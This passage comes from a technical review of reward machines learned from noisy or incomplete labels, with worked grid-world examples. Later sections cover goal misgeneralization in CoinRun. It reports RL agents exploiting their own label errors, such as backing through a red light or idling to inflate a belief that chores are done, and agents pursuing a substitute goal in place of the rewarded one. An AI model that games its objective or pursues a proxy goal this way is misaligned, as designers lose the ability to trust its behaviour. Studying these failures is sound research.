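Suppose the agent takes 10,800 readings, spread evenly over the cells. It takes 200 of them at a coffee machine, where the coffee sensor fires 198 times. The other 10,600 readings produce 106 false alarms, so about a third of all detections are false. Because the office occupies only one cell, an office sensor of the same quality would be right in 48% of its detections. The coffee sensor is much more reliable when it doesn't fire, since the probability that the agent is at a coffee machine is then about 0.0002.

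The 65% also depends on where the agent goes. An agent that has learned to fetch coffee spends more than 2 steps in 108 at the machine, so a larger share of its detections are true. Agents explore at random early in training, so their labels are least reliable when they need data to infer the task.

Lorenzo Nodari and Federico Cerutti tested existing reward-machine algorithms with noisy labels and, as Li and colleagues report, found them brittle. Wrong labels led agents to skip necessary subtasks or pursue the wrong objective.

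### A single false obstacle

Verginis, Koprulu and colleagues (2022), in *Joint Learning of Reward Machines and Policies*, show that one mislabeled cell can leave a task with no correct reward machine at all. Their example is a grid with two rows and five columns, where the agent has to bring coffee to the office without touching an obstacle:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top row | start | coffee | | | |
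| Bottom row | | obstacle | obstacle | office | |

Suppose the sensor gets every cell right except the fourth in the top row, where it reports an obstacle that isn't there. One agent walks along the top row to column 4 and then goes down to the office. Another leaves the top row at column 3, goes down into a real obstacle, and then moves right to the office. Both produce the label trace { }, {coffee}, { }, {obstacle}, {office}. The first agent earns 1 and the second earns nothing, so no function of the labels can give the right reward to both. (The paper's second route goes through both obstacles and matches the first only after blank and repeated labels are removed.)

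A missed detection on a single trip can create the same kind of contradiction, but here the error recurs on every visit to the same place, so collecting more traces only adds more contradictions.

A reward machine can sometimes fit all the rewards despite an error in a relevant proposition. In a variant by Verginis and colleagues, the agent may bring either coffee or water, and the sensor mistakes the water for coffee. A reward machine still fits because the task treats the two alike.

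They extend JIRP, the algorithm that revises a hypothesis machine whenever the rewards contradict it. For each cell and proposition, the agent keeps a probability that the proposition is true there and updates it by Bayes' rule after each sensor reading. JIRP then runs on the labels with a probability of at least 0.5. Once the updated probabilities differ enough from the ones in use, the agent switches to the new ones and discards the hypothesis machine and the action values. It also discards all stored counterexamples, which JIRP alone would never remove.

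Verginis and colleagues prove that the algorithm converges almost surely to an optimal policy if the episodes are as long as JIRP's own theorem requires and the estimated labels are correct in every state after finitely many episodes. The theorem therefore covers labeling errors only if they eventually stop.

In experiments on house floor plans, the agent had to go to a bedroom or office and then to the kitchen. The algorithm inferred a machine on all 75 test plans under each of four sensor models, and the median run converged after 40,000 to 49,000 training steps. When the agent started with a random belief and never updated it, inference took unreasonably long on 12 plans and a median of about 190,000 steps on the other 63.

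A result from OfficeWorld shows how much this method depends on knowing the sensor's error rates. The median run took 776,000 steps whether the simulated sensor was always right or always reported the opposite of the truth. The algorithm had the error rates of both sensors, so it could recover the truth from the second by reversing its reports. These experiments also drew a new reading on each visit, so errors averaged out. If a sensor makes the same mistake every time the agent is in a certain cell, repeated readings will make the agent more confident in the mistake.

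### Three ways to track the node

Li and colleagues consider an agent that has the correct reward machine but cannot consult L. It receives the true rewards during training but must act without them afterward. Because it is uncertain about the labels, it is also uncertain which node it is at. Its task is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), an MDP in which the agent sees only part of the state. The full state is the pair (s, u), and the node u is hidden.

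Losing access to L does not always change the best behavior. An agent that sees the whole environment state could in principle work out every label from its history. If it sees only part of the state, the labels may contain information it can't get any other way. In the paper's example, the environment is randomly placed in one of two identical-looking states and stays there, and the agent earns 1 at each step if its action matches the state. The agent can only guess which action to take unless it has the label for a proposition that holds in just one of the states.

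Li and colleagues compare three ways of using the agent's estimator, the abstraction model, to track the node.

- **Naive tracking** takes the estimator's best guess at each label as true and moves to the node that the machine prescribes. After one wrong guess, the agent may be at the wrong node for the rest of the episode.
- **Independent belief updating** keeps a probability for each node. The new probability of node u is the sum of ũ(u′) · P(σ) over all pairs of a node u′ and a label σ with δᵤ(u′, σ) = u. Here ũ(u′) is the old probability of u′, and P(σ) is the estimated probability of the label σ.
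- **Temporal dependency modeling** skips the labels and predicts the node directly from the whole history, for example with a recurrent neural network trained on histories with known nodes.

*Noisy Symbolic Abstractions for Deep RL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2022), an earlier version of this work, analyzed the first two methods and traced both to previous research. It also notes that an advantage of estimating labels is that the same estimator can be used with any reward machine that has the same vocabulary. A network that predicts nodes works for only one machine, so a new task requires new training data.

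The third method, temporal dependency modeling, has a compensating advantage: it is consistent even when the agent sees only part of the state. Li and colleagues call a method consistent if some ideal estimator would make it produce exactly the probability of each node given the history. The other two methods are consistent only when the agent sees the full state.

Independent updating fails this test because it cannot use later evidence to correct an earlier belief. Suppose a coin toss decides whether proposition A is true or false for the whole episode, and the machine moves permanently from u₀ to u₁ as soon as A is true. At first the agent sees nothing informative, so it should give each node a probability of 0.5. Then it sees that A has been false all along, so the probability of u₁ should drop to 0. But no transition leads out of u₁, so the updating formula can never lower that probability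 below 0.5, whatever label probabilities the estimator supplies.

### Digging in the same place

The mining robot that can't tell gold from iron pyrite shows how independent updating can go wrong with far less exotic machinery.

Take a cell to which its estimator gives a 0.3 chance of gold. After one dig, the robot's probability of still having no gold is 0.7. Independent updating treats a second dig in that cell as a new chance and multiplies by 0.7 again. After k digs, the belief that the robot has gold is

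1 − 0.7ᵏ,

which is 0.51 after two digs, 0.83 after five and 0.97 after ten. In reality the cell either yields gold or it doesn't, so all the digs have the same result. The probability should stay at 0.3 no matter how often the robot digs.

The formula wrongly treats repeated readings of one fact as readings of separate facts. It would be correct for k different cells, each with an independent 0.3 chance of gold. Parac and colleagues find the same error in their own method. If the agent walks into a wall at the coffee machine, it stays in the cell and gets the same label again. Three such labels, each with a coffee probability of 0.65, bring its belief that it has coffee to 0.65, then 0.88, then 0.96.

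For mining, one can fix this by counting only the first dig in each cell, which Li and colleagues used as their third method. But this rule needs a list of visited cells, and it doesn't carry over to camera images, where two slightly different views can share the same error.

### Traffic Light and Kitchen

Li and colleagues then tested the methods in two small grid worlds that the agent sees through images. In Traffic Light, the agent drives along a road to collect a package and returns home, earning a reward of 1 for each stage. The road passes a traffic light that stays green or red for random lengths of time. The agent can go forward or backward, wait, or turn around, but its camera faces forward, so it can't see the light if it backs into the intersection. If it runs a red light, the penalty comes only when it gets home.

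In Kitchen, a cleaning robot starts in the foyer and has to make sure three chores are done before it leaves the house. Each chore is already done at the start with probability 1/3, and the robot can't see which ones until it enters the kitchen. It gets a reward of 1 for leaving with everything clean, and loses 0.05 for opening the kitchen door and 0.05 for each chore it does.

To build the estimators, the researchers recorded 2,000 episodes of random behavior in each environment and trained neural networks on the true labels and nodes. They kept training these networks on new data while the agents learned, to rule out a lack of data as the cause of the failures. An "oracle" agent with access to L served as the upper bound. Another agent had a recurrent network for memory and no information about the reward machine. The researchers ran each method eight times.

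Temporal dependency modeling came close to the oracle in both final reward and learning speed. The memory-only agent made little progress anywhere. The other two methods each failed in a different place:

| Environment | Naive tracking | Independent updating | Temporal dependency modeling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold Mining | Digs up pyrite and goes straight to the depot | Digs repeatedly in the same cells | Digs in several cells, then goes to the depot |
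| Traffic Light | Backs through the intersection, even on red | Waits for green | Waits for green |
| Kitchen | Enters and does the chores | Wanders around outside | Enters and does the chores |

The agent that backs through the intersection exploits an error in its own labels. The light is red less than half the time, so the best guess for an unseen light is "not red", and naive tracking records no violation. Backing through is also faster than waiting. The agent still received the true penalty during training, but only at the end of the trip, and its estimated node had no record of the crossing that caused it. This is presumably why training didn't correct the behavior.

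In Kitchen, independent updating raises the belief that a given chore has been done to 1 − (2/3)ᵗ after t steps outside. After ten steps, that belief is 98% for each chore and about 95% for all three. The correct probability for all three is 1/27, or just under 4%. The agent can therefore raise its belief that the kitchen is clean by waiting in the foyer, which also avoids the penalty for opening the door.

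Naive tracking solved Kitchen with a belief that was also wrong. Each chore is more likely to be undone than done, so the agent assumed that all three were undone and went in to look. Its success shows that good behavior is weak evidence of correct labels. Conversely, inaccurate estimates are weak evidence of bad behavior. In a third environment, Colour Matching, a simulated robot car has to touch a pillar of a named color. All three methods learned effective policies there, but only temporal dependency modeling estimated the node accurately on recorded random trajectories. The labels were most uncertain when the car was just close enough to the pillar to count as touching it. A trained agent could avoid this problem by driving closer, but someone analyzing a fixed log cannot.

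Li and colleagues also tried GPT-4o, a general vision-language model from 2024, as the label estimator in Traffic Light, without training it for the task. It did nearly as well as the specially trained network when combined with naive tracking or independent updating. A good general-purpose labeler makes fewer errors, but the agent can still count one error many times because of how it combines the labels.

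### Learning a machine from noisy traces

Li and colleagues give their agents the correct reward machine, whereas Parac and colleagues' Prob-IRM learns it from noisy labels while the agent trains. Prob-IRM builds on ISA. When labels are noisy, however, there may be no machine that fits every trace, and a machine that does fit them all may reproduce the sensor's mistakes. Prob-IRM therefore allows ILASP, ISA's logic-programming system, to leave some traces unexplained for a penalty.

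A noisy trace records the sensors' probability for every proposition at every step. Prob-IRM turns each noisy trace into ten ordinary ones by randomly drawing each proposition according to its probability, then removes blank labels and consecutive repetitions. Suppose a trip succeeds and the only uncertain detection is coffee, with a probability of 0.8. About eight of the ten samples will be {coffee}, {office}, and about two will be {office}.

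**Weighting.** Each distinct sample becomes an example with a penalty that ILASP pays if the machine gets its outcome wrong. The penalty is proportional to

(k + 0.25m) / n,

where k is how many times the sample came up, n is the number of examples with the same outcome, and m is the number of matching traces generated from the previous machine. Dividing by n keeps rare successes from being swamped by common failures. The traces from the previous machine serve as a memory, since a well-trained agent repeats a few good routes and stops producing the failures that show what the machine should reject.

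ILASP minimizes the length of the machine's description plus the penalties of the examples it gets wrong. Suppose the agent also goes straight to the office without coffee. This adds {office} as an unfinished trace, while the bad samples from the successful trip include {office} as a goal trace. No machine can classify {office} both ways. With this contradiction, JIRP's search would never end, but ILASP incurs the smaller penalty, which with enough data will usually be the one for the bad samples.

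This works best when the sensor gives intermediate probabilities where it is likely to be wrong. If it misses the coffee machine altogether, the probability of coffee is about 0.0002 and practically all ten samples lack coffee. Only samples from other trips, on which the sensor did detect the machine, can outweigh them.

When labels are noisy, a trace that contradicts the current machine may reflect a sensor error, so Prob-IRM decides when to relearn the machine by tracking how well it predicts outcomes over many episodes. During an episode, the agent uses the independent-updating formula to update its belief about which node it is in. At the end, it learns for certain whether it succeeded, failed or did neither. The error is −log p, where p is the probability that its belief gave to the actual outcome. If the average error since the last revision exceeds 0.6, which corresponds to a typical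 p of about 55%, ILASP searches for a new machine. The agent adopts the new machine only if it scores better than the old one, and only after a minimum number of episodes.

With these penalties, ISA is no longer guaranteed to converge. Parac and colleagues construct a task in which the agent may visit either A or B. They set the penalty for adding a transition to the machine at 6 and the total penalty for ignoring all the examples at 10. When the agent has visited A and B equally often, ignoring one of them incurs a smaller penalty (5) than describing both (6). As the balance of visits shifts, the learner can alternate forever between "visit A" and "visit B", even with perfect labels. Parac and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice because the number of new traces needed for each switch grows exponentially, reaching about 500 million by the hundredth revision.

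### How well Prob-IRM works

The experiments set "sensor confidence", the probability that a detection is true, to 100%, 90% or 80%. This differs from the sensor's accuracy. With two coffee machines on 108 cells, 90% confidence requires a sensitivity and specificity of about 99.8%, and 80% requires about 99.5%. In the main experiments, only the sensor for the first proposition the task needs is noisy. If the task can begin with either coffee or mail, both of those sensors are noisy.

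Parac and colleagues compared Prob-IRM with an agent given the correct handcrafted machine, with ISA, and with recurrent PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm that uses a neural network as its memory. The first three tasks in the table are in OfficeWorld. The others are in WaterWorld, where positions and speeds are continuous and the agent has to touch moving colored balls.

| Task | Prob-IRM | ISA | Recurrent PPO |
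|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee, then office | Matches the handcrafted machine at every level, but takes longer | Good at 100%, much worse with noise | Never succeeds consistently |
| Coffee and mail in any order, then office | Close to the handcrafted machine at every level | Good at 100%, even worse with noise than on the coffee task | Fails |
| A, B, C, D in order | Succeeds at 100% and 90%, weaker at 80% | Good at 100%, does not converge with noise | Fails |
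| Red, green, blue in order | Succeeds at every level | Good at 100%, much worse with noise | Much slower |
| Red before green, blue at any time | Matches the handcrafted machine | Worse with noise | Slower, but succeeds |
| Red, green, blue, cyan in order | Succeeds at every level | Fails even at 100% | Makes no progress |

ISA's results are the clearest evidence that exact labels matter for inference. It does well on five of the six tasks when the labels are exact, but a sensor that is wrong a few times in a thousand is enough to spoil those results. ISA timed out on the sixth task because the training setup gave it many conflicting traces at once, so that failure is not evidence about noise. Prob-IRM's weak result on A, B, C, D at 80% confidence comes mostly from one difficult set of maps.

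Noise becomes a serious obstacle as tasks get longer. In a separate test at 80% confidence, agents had to visit a growing number of places in order. They did well with up to three places, began to do worse with four, and dropped drastically with five. Parac and colleagues explain that the chance of a successful trace without errors shrinks exponentially with the length of the task. If each needed detection has a 0.8 probability of appearing in a sample, then 51% of samples contain all three detections for a three-place task and 33% contain all five for a five-place task, even before counting false alarms. The search also gets harder. ILASP took less than 0.01% of the training time on the coffee task, but an average of 27% on A, B, C, D at 80% confidence, and 75% in the worst case.

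*Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels* (Parać, Nodari and colleagues, 2024) presents an earlier version of the method. When all the sensors relevant to the coffee task were noisy and confidence was 50%, the experiments didn't finish within 24 hours. The researchers put the practical limit at about 75% confidence, which means an accuracy of 99.4% for the coffee sensor in the example above. The vision-language model that Parać, Ardon and colleagues tested on scenes of a robot arm got 85.7% of the labels right. Its propositions were less rare, which makes each detection more trustworthy, but the gap is still large.

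Parać and colleagues also tested the simpler alternative of accepting any proposition whose probability exceeds a threshold. With all sensors at 80% confidence, a threshold of 0.7 worked well, but a threshold of 0.9 rejected every detection, so the agents learned nothing. Choosing between these thresholds therefore requires knowing the sensors' confidence.

### When the wrong machine works better

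In the 2026 experiments with noise on all the relevant sensors, Prob-IRM did better on the coffee task than the agent with the handcrafted machine, even though the handcrafted machine is the correct one. The independent-updating formula again explains this. When a sensor detects nothing, there is still a small probability that it missed something, and the formula adds these probabilities up. With the 99% coffee sensor, an agent that gets no detection in 500 steps ends up with a belief of about 9% that it has coffee. When the office sensor is noisy as well, belief accumulates on the accepting node, and the episode can end before the agent has done anything. The machine Prob-IRM learns slows this accumulation.

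This is good news for someone who wants a capable agent, but it also means that a high return does not show that the learned machine describes the task correctly. Prob-IRM's main results are all learning curves, which show that its machines are useful for training under noise, but not how often they are identical to the true ones up to renaming.

The test with trained classifiers is closer to real use. Parac and colleagues collected labeled observations from 1,000 random episodes of the coffee task and trained a linear classifier for each proposition. They measured quality with the F1 score, which combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of true events detected, and is 1 for a perfect classifier. The average score was 0.94 for coffee, 0.72 for the office and 0.59 for decorations. Prob-IRM and the handcrafted machine both finished well below full reward, with Prob-IRM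 slightly lower.

Since the correct machine did hardly better, most of the loss came from the labels, not from errors in learning the machine. The kind of error may have mattered as well as the amount. A fixed classifier gives the same answer each time the agent is in the same cell, so its mistakes repeat, and independent updating handles repeated mistakes worst. Parac and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in their formula but report that it had minimal practical impact in their experiments. Modeling temporal dependencies would address it, but they point out that this requires true labels for training.

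### What these methods take for granted

None of this work assumes that the agent receives exact labels, but all of it keeps other assumptions that are easy to satisfy in a simulator and much harder for an observer trying to infer a trained agent's goal.

- **The right vocabulary.** Every method starts with a list of propositions that is sufficient for the task, and noise affects only whether they are true at a given step. An observer can propose a list but has no guarantee that it contains what the agent's goal depends on.
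- **Known error rates or true labels.** Verginis and colleagues give the agent the probabilities that its sensors are right. Prob-IRM needs the sensitivity and specificity of each sensor and how often each proposition occurs, and its trained classifiers needed true labels. Li and colleagues train on true labels and true nodes. An observer can check a detector for "the agent is at the office" against human judgment. No one can supply true labels for whatever the agent itself treats as an office, if that differs from what people mean by the word.
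- **Observed rewards or outcomes.** JIRP's extension compares predicted rewards with real ones, Li and colleagues use true rewards in training, and Prob-IRM assumes that the agent knows for certain how each episode ended. A trained agent usually acts without receiving rewards. Even if the training rewards are on record, they describe the task its designers set, and the agent may have learned to pursue something else.

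The missing outcomes are the most serious loss, because these methods need them to correct wrong labels. Prob-IRM can correct for a missed coffee detection only because the trace is marked as successful. If an observer has no outcomes and records every trace as unfinished, the best-scoring machine is one that never leaves its first node. That machine fits all the data, however noisy the labels are, but contains no information about the goal. The observer has to get that information from the agent's choices of action instead.

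## When the vocabulary lacks the proposition the goal depends on

A labeling function can assign every label correctly and still lack a proposition that the reward depends on. If two histories have the same label trace but earn different rewards, no reward machine of any size can give the correct reward for both, because labels are its only input. For example, if 70% of the histories with a certain trace earn a reward and 30% earn nothing, every machine gets at least 30% of them wrong, no matter how many the researcher records.

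Tasks that need no memory have the same problem. Krug and Neider point out that a reward machine can reward an agent for being in one particular state only if the labeling function marks that state. An ordinary reward function r(s, a, s′) could express the same reward without labels.

### A corridor without a word for coffee

Suppose a corridor has four cells. The coffee machine is in cell 1, the agent starts in cell 2, cell 3 is blank, and the office is in cell 4. The agent moves left or right, and the episode ends at the office. The reward there is 1 if the agent has been to the coffee machine and 0 otherwise. The vocabulary contains "office" but not "coffee".

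| Trip | Cells | Labels | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 2, 3, 4 | { }, {office} | 0 |
| Coffee | 2, 1, 2, 3, 4 | { }, { }, { }, {office} | 1 |
| Hesitant | 2, 3, 2, 3, 4 | { }, { }, { }, {office} | 0 |

Suppose first that the log contains all three trips. The coffee trip and the hesitant trip have the same labels but different rewards, so a learner that requires an exact fit, such as JIRP, finds no machine. This is the best available outcome, because the contradiction proves that something is wrong. A method that tolerates noise, such as Prob-IRM, can hide the contradiction. If hesitant trips are rare, it incurs the penalty for misclassifying them and returns a machine that fits the other trips, treating the mismatch as sensor error.

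If we remove the hesitant trip, which an efficient agent would never make, path length becomes a perfect substitute for coffee in the remaining data, since the rewarded trip has three blank steps and the unrewarded one has only one. The learner can fit both trips with three nodes. The first blank step leads from u₀ to u₁, the second from u₁ to u₂, further blank steps change nothing, and reaching the office earns a reward only from u₂. (Two nodes are too few, because any two-node machine is at the same node after three blank steps as after one.) With "coffee" in the vocabulary, two nodes would have been enough. The extra node stands for "has taken a while", and nobody could tell from the machine alone that it was a stand-in for coffee.

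An agent that trains on this machine may well reveal the machine's error by trying the hesitant trip and receiving no reward, but a researcher with a fixed log gets no such correction.

An optional "non-stuttering" constraint in the 2026 method of Shehab and colleagues can stop a learner from counting blank steps. It keeps the machine from changing state while a label repeats, so repeated labels can be dropped from the data. In the corridor, the direct trip and the coffee trip then both shrink to { }, {office}, but their rewards are 0 and 1, so the contradiction returns. The constraint is therefore an easy test for a missing proposition, but only for tasks in which waiting doesn't matter.

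Finally, suppose the log contains only coffee trips because someone kept only the successes. The smallest machine that fits the log has one node and gives a reward at the office. This machine is wrong because it would also reward arriving without coffee. Adding "coffee" to the vocabulary would not change the result, because the same one-node machine would still be the smallest that fits.

### An office beyond the coffee machine

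In the last case someone had discarded the failures. Sometimes the environment does not allow them in the first place. Parac and colleagues describe a version of the coffee task in which the agent can reach the office only after it has been to the coffee machine. The vocabulary is complete and the labels are correct. At least two machines fit everything that can happen:

- "Coffee, then office", with a node for "no coffee yet", a node for "has coffee" and the accepting node.
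- "Office", with one working node and the accepting node.

A method that looks for the smallest machine returns "office". It would need the extra node only if it saw the agent reach the office without coffee and get no reward, and that trip is impossible. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues had already found the same problem with ISA. They show an OfficeWorld grid where ISA, if trained on that grid alone, learns an automaton for the coffee task that doesn't include coffee. They call this overgeneralization and attribute it to learning a minimal automaton from positive examples only.

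Without a preference for small machines, a learner could give every recorded trace its own chain of nodes, fitting the data perfectly but predicting nothing about new traces. The same preference leads the learner to drop whatever the data do not require, which here includes coffee. JIRP's guarantee still holds because it covers only label traces that the environment can produce, and the machine without coffee is correct on all of them.

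The omission is harmless for an agent that will always work in that building, but it matters to someone who wants to know what the task is. If the office gets a second door, the small machine will reward an agent that arrives with nothing.

One remedy is to add the missing negative examples artificially. Parac and colleagues cite a method by H. Hasanbeig and colleagues that searches for label traces that the current machine accepts but the environment cannot produce. It adds these as negative examples and relearns the machine until none remain. In the example, the trace {office} becomes a negative example, so the learner has to include the coffee label again. The method searches only traces up to a chosen length l, and Parac and colleagues note that the right l depends on the task and is hard to pick. With OfficeWorld's nine labels, there are 9⁵ = 59,049 traces of length 5 and about 3.5 billion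 of length 10, though the method needs only those that the current machine accepts.

Using impossible traces as negative examples raises a deeper problem for inferring a goal, because it assumes those traces would not be rewarded, which nobody has observed. Suppose the designer only wanted the agent to reach the office, and the coffee machine stands in the only corridor leading there. The impossible traces are the same as before, so the remedy again produces "coffee, then office", which is now the wrong answer. It recovers the order of events in the building but leaves open whether the task requires that order.

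Varying the environment settles the question. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues train on sets of 50 randomly generated grids, some of which let the agent reach the office without coffee, and the rewards in those grids show whether coffee matters. They note that, for tasks the agent cannot irreversibly fail, hand-picked grids would be enough, with at most one needed for each way of completing the task. They chose random grids so that their own knowledge of the answer would not influence the experiment, but a random set may not include a grid that settles the question. Varying the environment also requires someone who can rebuild it and knows the true rewards in the new version.

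Parac and colleagues suggest that a general solution may need an explicit causal model of how propositions depend on each other, which they leave for future work. They also observe that sensor noise can accidentally help. If the office sensor gives a false alarm before the agent has coffee, the log includes an unfinished trace containing {office}, and the small machine no longer fits the log.

### Propositions that are true at the same steps

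In the building with one corridor, coffee always comes before the office. Two propositions p and q are more strictly dependent when they are true at exactly the same steps throughout the data. For any machine that reacts to p, there is then another of the same size that reacts to q and gives the same output on every trace in the data, so choosing the smallest machine does not determine which proposition to use.

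The number of alternatives grows quickly. If k propositions always coincide, only two of their 2ᵏ combinations ever occur, all true and all false. The data determine how a transition responds to those two but not to the other 2ᵏ − 2, so 2^(2ᵏ − 2) different conditions fit equally well. There are four such conditions for two propositions ("p", "q", "p and q", and "p or q"), 64 for three, and about a billion for five.

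Whether a vocabulary is sufficient also depends on the environment, because the formal condition covers only histories that can occur. If p and q always occur together, a vocabulary containing only q is sufficient for a task about p. If the environment changes so that one can occur without the other, the same vocabulary becomes insufficient, even though the task and the labeling function have not changed.

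An agent in training faces the same ambiguity. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line placed at random in a maze, then tested it in mazes with a yellow gem and a red line. "Yellow" and "line" had coincided in every training maze, so the rewards did not distinguish between them. The agent went for the gem 89% of the time in 102 trials, not counting trials in which the red line blocked the way to it. "Yellow" and "line" are equally simple as propositions, so a rule that favors small machines would not have predicted this choice, which was determined by the network's learning biases.

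### CoinRun

The best-known case of this kind comes from CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced it to test how well agents handle new levels. The agent starts at the far left, and a single coin lies at the far right. Only the coin gives a reward, and the level ends when the agent collects the coin, dies, or reaches 1,000 steps.

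Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 such levels for 200 million steps, with a reward of 10 for the coin. They then moved the coin to a random reachable place. The agents still dodged obstacles well, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The researchers call this goal misgeneralization, which means that an agent in a new situation keeps its abilities but pursues a goal other than the one its rewards specified.

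Later experiments support the main finding and make it more precise. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication with a different learning algorithm, ten training runs and 1,000 test episodes per run. Agents trained with the coin at the end earned almost the same reward whether the coin was visible or not. This is strong evidence because it compares the same agents in both conditions, so the result doesn't depend on choosing a good baseline.

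In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) tested a standard agent on 50,000 levels with moved coins, and it collected the coin in 59.13% of them. This is weak evidence of even partial success, since a crude policy that only ran and jumped to the right collected the coin in 55.50%, because the coin often lies in the way. Armstrong and colleagues think the agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava may explain the difference. Their figures differ a good deal from those of Langosco and colleagues, who used another baseline.

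Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) suggest in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* that a CoinRun agent's internal features do not represent the coin at all. Their evidence comes from a second policy, trained to decide when the agent should hand over to an expert. When this policy worked from raw images, it called the expert in 11.4% of the steps with a coin in view and in no other steps. When it worked from the agent's features, it called the expert less often with a coin in view (6.1%) than without one (13.4%).

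It is less clear how much variety would have prevented the problem. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues found that behavior improved greatly when just 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, it was enough to spread the coins over the last 20% of each level. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) shows with three grid worlds that the 2% figure is not a general rule. The paper calls a level "non-distinguishing" if every policy that is optimal for the substitute goal is also optimal for the true one, so the level never penalizes an agent for optimally pursuing the substitute. In two of the three worlds, standard training failed until about 10% of the levels distinguished the goals. In the third, about 1% was enough.

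The threshold exists because training can stop before the agent's return is optimal. If returns are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, an agent that pursues the substitute everywhere loses at most 1 on each distinguishing level and nothing on the rest. Its average loss is therefore at most α, the share of distinguishing levels. If training stops once the agent is within ε of the best possible return, this agent counts as fully trained whenever α is no larger than ε.

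Abdel Sadek and colleagues reduce the problem by training more on levels where the agent's reward falls furthest below what it could have earned. In a maze where the cheese is usually in the corner, this worked when only 1% of the training levels put the cheese elsewhere. The method needs correct rewards in those levels and a way to find or create them.

### Three vocabularies for one agent

An observer who wants to describe the CoinRun agent with a reward machine must first choose propositions. Let "coin" be true when the agent touches the coin, and "end" be true when it reaches the right end of the level. In training, both become true at the last step of every successful episode and at no other time.

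| Vocabulary | Smallest machine from training behavior | From behavior after the coin moves |
|---|---|---|
| coin | Pays at the coin | Still pays at the coin, and the agent seems to fail in 41% of levels |
| end | Pays at the end | Pays at the end |
| coin, end | Four candidates: pays at the coin, at the end, at both together, or at either | Pays at the end, if the observer allows for coins touched by accident |

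If "coin" is the only proposition, the observer infers from the training data the reward machine the designers intended, and has no reason to doubt it. Moving the coin gives the observer little evidence against it. The agent's label traces now contain {coin} in about 59% of levels and only blanks in the rest, so the observer would naturally conclude that the agent is pursuing the coin and has become worse at getting it. Langosco and colleagues carefully distinguish a loss of ability from a change of goal, but this vocabulary cannot express the difference because it has no proposition for the place the agent goes to instead.

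If "end" is the only proposition in the vocabulary, the observer can describe the agent fairly accurately but the task poorly. The observer can detect this problem only with the rewards from the moved-coin levels. In those levels, the same sequence of empty labels ends with a reward of 10 in one level and no reward in another, so no reward machine over this vocabulary fits the rewards.

With both propositions in the vocabulary, four candidates fit the training behavior, and levels where the coin has been moved can distinguish them. Counting labels misleadingly favors "coin", because the agent touches the coin in 59% of levels and reaches the end without it in at most 41%. The evidence for "end" comes from comparing the agent with agents that cannot see the coin, and from episodes like one that Armstrong and colleagues show, where the agent jumps against the right-hand wall while the coin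 lies in plain view behind it.

"End" is also ambiguous. In training, the end of the level was both the farthest point to the right and the place with a wall. Langosco and colleagues separated the two by making the wall permeable. The agent ran through the wall all 114 times it reached it, so "as far right as possible" describes its behavior better than "at the wall".

The agent's critic, the part of the network that estimates future reward during training, produced its highest estimates just before the wall. In 950 images, the presence of a coin made no significant difference to these estimates. An observer would have chosen "at the wall" based on the critic but "right" based on the agent's behavior.

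### Listing more propositions

Listing every object, place and event in CoinRun would probably supply the missing proposition, but it would also greatly increase the number of possible machines. With |AP| propositions there are 2^|AP| labels, and a machine with n nodes has n^(n · 2^|AP|) possible sets of transitions.

| Propositions | Labels | Two-node machines | Pairs of propositions |
|---|---|---|---|
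| 1 | 2 | 16 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 256 | 1 |
| 4 | 16 | about 4 billion | 6 |
| 8 | 256 | about 10¹⁵⁴ | 28 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | about 10^631306 | 190 |

These figures overstate the practical difficulty because most labels never occur and learners restrict the machines they consider. For example, ISA allowed one condition between any two nodes in its OfficeWorld experiments. A condition can require, forbid or ignore each proposition, so there are 3^|AP| possible conditions, or 6,561 for eight propositions and about 3.5 billion for 20.

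Irrelevant propositions still slow the learner down. With all eight OfficeWorld propositions, ISA took an average of 18.9 seconds to learn automata for the coffee-and-mail task and 163.2 seconds for visiting A, B, C and D in order. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues write that keeping only the propositions a task needs makes learning much simpler, since there are fewer possible automata and ILASP no longer has to learn which propositions matter. But only someone who knows the task can remove the others, so this doesn't help an observer who added propositions because they didn't know which ones it needed.

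Faster machines and better solvers will reduce computing time, but they won't reduce coincidences between propositions, which are the larger problem and become more common as the list grows. Suppose any two propositions have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being true at exactly the same steps of a log. Eight propositions make 28 pairs, so a coincidence is unlikely. A hundred make 4,950 pairs, with about five expected coincidences, and a thousand make 499,500 pairs, with about 500. The true rate depends on the environment and is presumably much higher for events at the end of an episode. A CoinRun list might include "touches the coin", "reaches the end", "touches the end wall", "stands on the last platform" and "has no ground left ahead". On levels where all five become true at the final step, they coincide and allow a billion different conditions.

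Adding propositions to the vocabulary therefore replaces one failure with another that is harder to notice. If rewards are available, a vocabulary that is too small can produce a contradiction, where traces with the same labels have different rewards. No contradiction appears when many propositions coincide, and the learner returns one of many equally good machines without indicating that there were others.

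An observer can still use a long list to decide what to test. If the goal is one of k coinciding propositions, a well-designed level can make half of them true in one place and half in another, and the observer can then eliminate half the list by seeing where the agent goes. Ten such levels would be enough for a thousand candidates. Armstrong and colleagues come close to the simplest case. From the training rewards and unlabeled images of new levels, their method produced two candidate reward functions, one corresponding to going right and the other to getting the coin. A person chose between them, which takes one bit of information, and the retrained agent then collected the coin in 71.70% of levels. The method is proprietary, so outsiders cannot check how it arrived at those two candidates.

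Halving the list works only if someone can build the levels and the goal is one of the listed propositions, not a combination of several. It also works only for distinctions that somebody has thought to list. Langosco and colleagues could distinguish "at the wall" from "as far right as possible" because they suspected the two might differ and built a wall the agent could run through.

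## Learning the labels instead of being given them

Several research groups have tried to replace the ready-made labeling function with labeled examples, formulas over raw measurements, the outputs of a pretrained model, or rewards from a task whose structure is known.

### Learning what the symbols mean from rewards

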